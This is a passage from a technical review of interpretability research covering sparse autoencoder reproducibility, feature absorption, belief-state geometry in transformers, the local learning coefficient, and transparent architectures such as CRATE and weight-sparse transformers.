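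The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on its random starting weights, which would not happen if the data determined the dictionary and training reliably found it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders from different starting weights on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order. They paired the entries and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

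Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each individual entry reappears, using 96 training runs on GPT-2 in their main experiment. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Average active entries | Variance explained | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
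| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older method gives the most reproducible dictionary but the least accurate reconstruction. Training TopK for longer improved its reproducibility only up to a point, and about 8% of its dictionary entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable entries did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries were also not random, since those from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another. This suggests that training recovered the same subspace in each run but with different axes.

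Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the autoencoders found them almost every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and their entries reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This resembles the rotation problem, although it may not explain every unstable entry in a real network.

Even if every training run learns the same dictionary, an activation can have more than one description. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and at most two entries can be active. The activation (2, 1) is then either twice the first entry plus the second, or the first entry plus √2 times the third. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that this can happen in general and measured it on Pythia-160m. Matched directions from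 two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of entries active on the same input shared only 40% of their combined members. Allowing negative strengths raised this overlap to 63% but made reconstruction slightly worse.

They also proved that both the dictionary and the descriptions are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, if entries that are active on the same or similar inputs are close to perpendicular, and if the combinations are varied enough. But a penalty that made the entries closer to perpendicular reduced the overlap on Pythia to 53%, although it raised the overlap on an image model from 52% to 59%.

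### Splitting and absorption

Increasing a dictionary's size may also replace a general entry with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In feature absorption, a general entry stops activating on some inputs because a more specific entry has taken over its role there. Paulo and Belrose cite the example of an entry for "starts with the letter L" that may not activate on "lion".

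The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions p and c of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry along (p + c)/√2, with strength √2, reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. It also has an advantage under TopK because it uses one active entry instead of two.

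Peng and colleagues show a similar case in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 entries, the entry for the prefix "a" activated on 96% of examples with the prefix "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, the corresponding entry activated on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" entry activated on 87%. The direction of the "ab" entry was a mixture of "ab" and "a".

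They argue that larger dictionaries should recover the general feature. Absorption is exact only if the specific feature is never stronger than the general one. If "lion" has strength 2 and "starts with L" has strength 1, the merged entry adds too much of p, and the L entry cannot subtract the excess because strengths cannot be negative. The "a" entry did recover in the largest dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries as the largest, so much of the splitting may come from setting the sparsity too high.

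This prediction is part of what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, which holds that a dictionary too small for all the features should still recover the most common ones. More precisely, a dictionary of m entries trained with suitable sparsity recovers any feature that is active more often than a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. The proof assumes, among other things, that no feature always occurs with another, though a second version allows for hierarchies.

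They tested this on two embedding models with dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries, while the main directions of variation in the same collections matched in at most 15% of cases. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more between runs.

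The results are good evidence for a reproducible core of common features, but the criterion for a match is fairly loose. The threshold was a cosine of 0.7, as in the studies of random seeds. An entry exactly halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so an entry that merges two features can still count as a match.

### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers can compare the features a dictionary learns with the true ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. (Matryoshka training encourages the first part of the dictionary to learn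 general features by requiring it to reconstruct activations on its own.) When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

The layer is crowded, with typical interference of about √(20/100) = 0.45 for features of strength around 1. But TopK succeeded in the first test, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other three failed there because of how they learned.

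*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and with hierarchies and correlations among the features. It used dictionaries of 4,096 entries, since real dictionaries probably also have fewer entries than there are features. The best type of sparse autoencoder, Matryoshka, detected its features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

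Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to feature recovery. An autoencoder that chooses entries one at a time, subtracting each before choosing the next, reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. As the features became more crowded, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. These data were linear by construction, so curved features cannot explain the failures.

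### Random networks and restricted dictionaries

No correct set of entries is known for real activations, so researchers often ask a language model to describe each entry and then test whether the description predicts when the entry activates. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that entries from trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9b got similar scores. However, entries from the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, while those from the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

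Reproducibility across runs distinguishes trained models from random ones better. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a random copy, most of the stable entries disappeared, even though the automatic descriptions could still score well. A stable entry may still combine two features, because merging them can lower the penalty in every run.

Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained network and restricted the autoencoder's training. They froze either the encoder or the dictionary at its random initial values, or required each dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction.

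| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one concept at a time | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. However, the version with the cosine limit can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point.

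### Discovery without a unique dictionary

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, 2026) argue that its main use is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. They acknowledge that simpler methods often work better when the concept is already known. In one evaluation they cite, classifiers using dictionary entries did no better on 113 tasks than classifiers using the original activations. This is unsurprising, because the entries are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information. In another evaluation they cite, prompting and fine-tuning were better than dictionary entries at making a model write about a chosen concept.

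Unlike a probe, however, a dictionary can help researchers find concepts they did not specify in advance. Researchers have used dictionaries to find concepts that predict how many readers click on a headline. The dictionary does not have to be unique for this. If an entry leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label new headlines and test the idea directly, and the result does not depend on which training run produced the entry.

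The argument does not extend to showing that a concept is absent. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. But when Paulo and Belrose compared nine training runs, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run, and many of these had good descriptions. If one dictionary has no entry for deception, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

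## Bayesian accounts of activations and weights

A sparse autoencoder treats an activation as data and looks for hidden causes that could have produced it. Researchers can also treat the activation as the network's estimate of something hidden behind the text. If they know how the text was generated, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact value the estimate should have and compare it with the activations. Bayes' rule also applies to training, where the uncertain quantities are the weights. Singular learning theory uses it to measure how tightly the training data constrain them.

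### Why a good predictor needs beliefs

Suppose a source of text has two hidden states. In state 1 it produces the token A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and in state 2 these probabilities are reversed. After each token, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. A reader who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the state but can assign a probability to each one. These probabilities are the reader's belief state. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), a reader who sees an A updates it in two steps:

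1. Multiply each probability by the likelihood of A in that state, which gives (0.4, 0.1), and rescale so that the sum is 1. The result is (0.8, 0.2).
2. Allow for a change of state. The probability of state 1 is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the belief is (0.74, 0.26).

The next token is then A with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64. If it is B, the probability of state 1 falls to 0.43. The reader has now seen one A and one B, but the more recent token affects this probability more.

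For any number of states, the two steps combine into

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

where η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The matrix T belongs to the token just seen. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i produces this token and moves to state j.

The belief contains all the information in past tokens about future ones. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this property to define a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds that a transformer generally can't determine the hidden state exactly from the visible text, so even an optimal predictor can have only a belief about it.

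Predicting later tokens well requires storing more than the probabilities of the next token. Suppose a source repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit, and a reader starts at an unknown point. Whether the reader first sees "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But "01" must be the fixed part of the pattern, so the token after the next one is certainly 0. After "10", that token is 0 with a probability of only ¼, so a reader who treated the two cases alike would predict it less well.

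This argument is strictly valid for recurrent networks, which carry forward only their internal state. A transformer can attend to all earlier tokens, so it could in principle recompute the belief at each position without storing it. Whether trained transformers represent beliefs is therefore an empirical question.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The source stays in its current state 90% of the time. Each state produces its own token 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time.

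A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token updates the belief, and its update maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. For example, the token typical of state 1 turns certainty about state 1 into a 99% probability of state 1. It turns certainty about state 2 into probabilities of 37% for state 1, 59% for state 2 and 3% for state 3. Applying the three tokens' updates repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at ever smaller scales.

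Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final residual stream to the three probabilities. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone does not create the fractal.

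In Mess3, however, the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the network might represent only its next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which produces two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the mapped activations matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

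This shows that the network separates beliefs even when it does not need to for its next prediction. The result is weaker evidence about the beliefs' geometry because, as with the days of the week, a linear map from so many dimensions could fit almost any arrangement of the 36 points.

Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the network, but Emneby and colleagues later did. They shifted its activations towards 496 chosen beliefs and compared the resulting predictions with those that follow from each belief. The mean squared error was 0.21 when they found the plane by unpenalised regression, as Shai and colleagues had, but only 0.002 when they used ridge regression, so the network's predictions do depend on a represented belief. They intervened just before the output, so they did not test how the network updates the belief from one token to the next.

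### How attention approximates the update

Exact Bayesian updating processes tokens in order, whereas attention combines all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this difference. Its attention layer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. The corrections shrink by a constant factor with each additional token of distance and hardly depend on what the other tokens are.

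In the two-state example, one A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.3, and each later step multiplies that increase by 0.8. After two As, adding the increases gives 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.93, but the exact belief is 0.84. After three As the sum is 1.09, which is not a valid probability. In the trained network, the MLP appears to correct the sum. The activations between attention and the MLP formed a different fractal, which agreed with the additive formula, and the activations after the MLP closely matched the true beliefs. This is better evidence of a Bayesian computation than a successful probe, because the theory also predicted the intermediate error.

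A network could still have learned the right belief for each training sequence separately. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested this in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, using transformers with 4,051 parameters. Their sequences consist of groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each effect matches the cause with a probability set by the context. If this probability is 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause has the same value. Two effects that agree give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and two that disagree cancel out.

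In one of the three contexts, the networks never learned from examples in which the cause came after both effects. Their predictions for these cases were about ten times less accurate than their predictions on average, but still far better than a random baseline. The networks also had a coordinate that tracked the evidence about the cause, and changing it shifted their predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

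Real text depends on many hidden variables, and a joint belief about them would soon become too large to store. Five variables with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief needs 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or 10 in total, and lose no information if the variables remain independent once the tokens are known. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes of this size. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, and the subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, separate beliefs were no longer sufficient for the best predictions. The networks still formed separate beliefs first and added more dimensions only later in training.

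### From synthetic sources to natural text

All of these networks learned from synthetic sources with known hidden states. Nobody knows the hidden states behind natural text, so researchers have no exact belief to compare with the activations. The states are also not unique, since infinitely many hidden-state models can generate the same sequences. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) explains that some sources have compact descriptions whose beliefs do not form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

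Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to realistic text. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote the text while Jerpelea added one of eight sparse autoencoder directions to its activations. The hidden variable was the choice of direction, which stayed the same at each token with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text. A linear map from its activations recovered the exact belief about the direction with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

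A second transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first transformer's score therefore comes from recognising how each direction affects the text, and only the remaining 0.08 from having learned how the variable moves. The eight directions were chosen to be unrelated, but the first transformer's average activations for them lay partly on a circle in the order of the ring. This order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, which supports the idea that some feature manifolds come from the statistics of the training text. Jerpelea did not test whether the transformer uses the belief.

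In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) prompted an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. The activations traced a smooth curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another curve as the standard deviation changed with the mean fixed.

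They then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500:

- **Along a straight line.** They added half of the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The mean of the predictions rose to 500, but their spread became much too large.
- **Along the curve.** They moved the activation through the averages for the means in between. The mean rose as intended, and the spread stayed close to 100.

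Steering along a straight line takes activations outside the set that the model normally produces, and shifting the mean then also disturbs the spread. Sarfati and colleagues also steered with a family of probes, each trained for a different mean. Following the probes' changing directions worked well only for means between about 300 and 500.

These curves mostly show how the model arranges its best estimates, although Sarfati and colleagues describe them as posterior beliefs. An ideal observer who has seen 100 numbers from a distribution with a standard deviation of 100 is uncertain about the mean by only about 10, so there is little uncertainty to represent.

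A sudden change in the source shows more about how the model updates. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean followed quickly, while its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A Bayesian observer who assumed a constant source would average the whole list and predict a mean of only 336 after 100 new numbers. The model therefore does not update like that observer, though it might resemble one who expects the source to change.

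For natural text, the evidence is much thinner. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B on web text for groups of dictionary entries whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would, and found 13. If the position inside such a shape represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single entry in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three random groups did.

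Only one of the five groups had corners with clear enough meanings for a steering experiment. The corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third grammatical person. Steering towards a corner worked 42% of the time, compared with up to 36% for the random groups. This group's advantage in prediction disappeared in the interior, where a belief would be divided between states and its exact position should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it provides candidates for belief states in natural text but no confirmed case.

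### The local learning coefficient

The weights of a trained network are also an estimate, based on the training data. Many settings of the weights may fit the data about equally well, and singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how many. Start from trained weights w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

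V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that is usually less important. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the weights have a lot of freedom.

For a model with a single weight w, a loss of w² stays below ε when |w| < ε^½, an interval of length 2ε^½, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^¼, so λ = ¼.

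| ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If the data fix all d weights of a network, so that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, then the learning coefficient λ is d/2. Any remaining freedom in the weights lowers λ, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0 to it.

Curvature alone can give the wrong value of λ. Suppose a linear unit has an input weight u and an output weight v, and its contribution to the output should be zero. The loss is then (uv)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Where both are zero, every second derivative vanishes, as it would if neither weight were constrained. But the volume of nearby weights with loss below ε shrinks like ε^½ log(1/ε), so λ is ½.

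The coefficient matters because it affects which solutions Bayesian inference prefers. With n training examples and an average loss L(w), the posterior probability of w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)). Weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum are nearly as probable as the best ones, and they fill a volume of about n^(−λ). The whole region around w* therefore has a probability roughly proportional to exp(−nL(w*)) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

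F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 12. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 573, so the simpler solution is more probable. With 2,000 examples, they are about 1,076 and 1,071, so the more accurate solution is more probable. *Patterning* (2026) calls the preference for simpler solutions at equal loss "internal model selection". It suggests why a network might learn in stages, moving from simple solutions to complex ones. But ordinary training follows gradients and does not sample from the posterior, so the formula does not guarantee that a network will learn this way.

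### Estimates in transformers

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimator:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled weights − loss at w*)

The sampled weights come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss and γ keeps the samples near w*. Without the γ term, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, so the formula correctly gives ½ and ¼. Researchers draw the samples by taking small gradient steps and adding random noise to each one. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which tracks the coefficient during training, explains that γ has to let the samples cover the whole valley around w* without reaching neighbouring valleys.

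*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) summarises how researchers have used estimates of the local learning coefficient. Hoogland and others found that changes in the estimate marked stages of learning in small transformers. Wang and others used a refined version, which varies only one component's weights, to separate the roles of attention heads in models with known mechanisms. Researchers have since applied these and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but at that scale they had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with. They also can't check the estimates against exact values, which are hard to derive even for much simpler networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on these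 values for three-layer networks.

Ji and colleagues therefore first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs that Pythia-1B uses to complete nested brackets. They then measured the loss around the weights of all 144 of the model's heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

Under standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples did not describe the region around the trained weights. When γ was large enough to prevent this, the samples contained almost no information about the loss.

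When Ji and colleagues restricted the samples to weights that preserve the predictions, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. The estimate then depends almost entirely on curvature. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × sμ / (1 + sμ)

where s combines the settings of the sampler. This is close to ½ if sμ is large and close to 0 if it is small. With μ = 0.001, for example, the contribution is 0.05 at s = 100 and 0.45 at s = 10,000. If the curvatures fell into a large group and a tiny group, the total would settle at a stable value for a wide range of s. In Pythia-1B there was no such gap, and the total grew roughly fifteenfold as s rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The estimate is therefore not a fixed property of the component, and researchers can compare estimates only at the same settings.

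The estimates were also only partly successful at identifying the circuit. At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated coefficient correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of zero ablation. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also checked whether the geometry and the ablation effects changed at the same times during training. The total curvature around a component's weights changed along with its ablation effect (median correlation 0.51). But the correlation was almost the same (0.50) when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model, which suggests that much of it reflects a trend shared across components. The estimate at large s was more specific to each component, but it tracked changes in ablation effects much better outside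 the circuit (0.47) than inside it (0.09). They explain that a circuit component becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't increase the number of constrained directions.

Unlike the local measurements, the usual sampler's estimates correlated (0.46) with how well a probe could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which the model learns during training. Such estimates can therefore mark a real stage of learning even when they do not measure the local learning coefficient.

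## What it costs to build a transparent network

So far, researchers have tried to explain networks after training them. They can instead restrict a network from the start so that people can follow it more easily. Many people expect such a network to perform worse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between researchers who think that accuracy falls as transparency rises and others who think this trade-off is uncommon in practice.

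Rudin makes the best-known objection in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), calling it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data, such as medical or criminal records, where every column already has a meaning. On many of these problems, a short list of rules predicts about as well as a neural network. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, also cites recent studies in which carefully tuned transparent models rival opaque ones. The argument does not carry over directly to images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little and the model has to construct its own features.

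### When a restriction helps

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat transparency as a limit on the models that training may choose from. Let F be the set of all models under consideration and G the transparent ones. Every model in G is also in F, so

lowest training loss in G ≥ lowest training loss in F

Restricting training to a smaller set of models can never improve the best achievable training loss. It can still improve results on new data, because the smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training examples by accident.

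Suppose each case is described by 20 yes-or-no facts, so there are about a million possible cases. The correct label always matches the same one of these facts, but a random 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. There are 100 training examples.

| Models allowed | Training error | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any lookup table | 0% | About 50% |
| Rules that use one fact | About 10% | About 10% |

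The lookup table memorises the wrong labels and is no better than guessing on nearly every new case. But if the label is the exclusive-or of two facts, a rule that uses only one fact can't beat guessing either, and the restriction has no benefit. Real networks usually generalise far better than a lookup table, so they have less to gain from a restriction.

When a transparent network performs worse, it may be unable to express a good solution, it may be able to express one that training fails to find, or it may need much more computation to reach the same performance. The reason matters because better training methods can't help a network that is unable to express a good solution.

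### A gap that can be proved

Kumar proves a limit of expression for one type of network. A decision tree asks about one input at a time, for example whether x is above 0, and its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. A ReLU network can't jump, but it can climb steeply. The function

f(x) = [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − δ)] / δ

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to δ. Its slope changes from 0 to 1/δ and back, a total change of 2/δ. This is 20 for δ = 0.1 and 200 for δ = 0.01, and a perfect jump would make it infinite.

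With more inputs, a quantity called Radon total variation plays the same role, and Kumar proves that it is infinite for a decision tree. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed limit on this quantity therefore can't approximate the tree's output as closely as we like, no matter how many units it has.

The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Extra layers or ever-larger weights can remove the limit. The theorem also requires the network's raw score to match the tree's output of 0 or 1. If only the decision matters, using x as the score with a threshold at 0 gives the right decisions without any change of slope. Kumar constructs a similar score with finite total variation for a box in any number of dimensions.

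The decision tree is the transparent model here, and the network has difficulty copying it, so the result also doesn't show that transparent models are less accurate.

### Concepts with names

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Koh and others introduced these models in 2020 and reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on bird photographs and knee X-rays. The accuracy depends on the list of concepts, because a strict bottleneck can't distinguish two species that differ only in something not on the list.

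A less strict model can be more accurate than its named concepts allow, because its concept scores may leak extra information. Suppose the model scores "yellow wings" at 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for another. Both scores mean yes, but the final layer can use the difference to separate the species. The name then no longer fully describes what the score contributes. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this particular leak but may lower accuracy.

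### White-box transformers

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derived a whole network, CRATE, from a single objective. Its main ingredient is the coding rate

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ)

where the columns of Z are the vectors of N tokens, with d coordinates each. If the logarithm has base 2 and the vectors come from a Gaussian distribution, this estimates the number of bits per token needed to record them with an error of about ε. The fixed precision keeps the rate finite, which mutual information in a deterministic network need not be.

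Each layer also learns K subspaces with p dimensions each. The sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto them is

R_c(Z) = R(U₁ᵀZ) + … + R(U_KᵀZ)

with p in place of d. The objective is to maximise

R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ × (number of nonzero entries in Z)

Take two dimensions, ε = 0.5, tokens with an average squared length of 1, and the two axes as the subspaces.

| Tokens | R | R_c | R − R_c | Nonzero entries per token |
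|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one axis | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Half on each axis | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Spread evenly in all directions | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 2 |

The coding rates favour using both axes, and the last term favours keeping each token on one of them.

A CRATE layer improves this objective in two steps:

1. **Compress.** Take a gradient step that lowers R_c. The exact gradient requires inverting a matrix, so Yu and colleagues approximate it by moving each token towards similar tokens within each subspace. The result is a form of attention with one head per subspace, in which a single matrix replaces the separate query, key and value matrices.
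2. **Sparsify.** Rewrite the tokens with fewer nonzero entries, using a learned dictionary D: Z_new = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ), where η is the step size. This replaces the MLP. It is one step towards solving the sparse coding problem that sparse autoencoders also approximate. If the dictionary's entries are nearly orthogonal, the step leaves R almost unchanged.

On ImageNet, a CRATE model with about 22 million parameters classified 70.8% of images correctly, while a standard vision transformer of similar size classified 72.4% correctly. CRATE's disadvantage is clearer in the number of parameters it needs for similar accuracy. A standard transformer with only 5.7 million parameters reached 71.5%, slightly more than the 71.3% reached by the largest CRATE model, which had 78 million. The single matrix per head limits what CRATE can express, but Yu and colleagues also chose the simplest version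 of each step, so a better design might close part of the gap.

They call the network "fully mathematically interpretable", which is true of its design, since the derivation gives every operation a purpose. In trained models, R_c and the number of nonzero entries did fall from layer to layer in most cases. Untrained models did not reduce them effectively, so the design alone does not guarantee the reduction. The models also learned by minimising an ordinary classification loss, which does not directly reward compression or sparsity.

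The derivation does not show what the trained weights represent. A reader knows that a certain head compresses tokens towards a subspace, but not whether that subspace represents fur, sky or something without a name. Finding out requires the same probes and interventions as in any other network.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections can contribute less to superposition.

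Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. To measure transparency, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and counted the nonzero weights inside. At equal loss on general text prediction, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one.

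The string-closing circuit has only 9 connections between 12 nodes, which are units, attention channels, or points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. It works like this:

1. At the opening quotation mark, an early MLP computes two values. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark.
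3. The head copies the second value from there, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also do other things on other text.

A second circuit determines whether to close one list bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did have this effect in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the small size of a circuit.

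Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making it wider without adding nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and a lower loss, so larger models combined performance and transparency better. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

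The largest drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Some of the extra computation comes from optimisation, because many units stop responding to any input during training. The rest is largely due to hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and irregularly scattered weights do not fit into blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second with solid blocks and about 60 trillion without them. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but think sparse networks can never be as efficient as dense ones.

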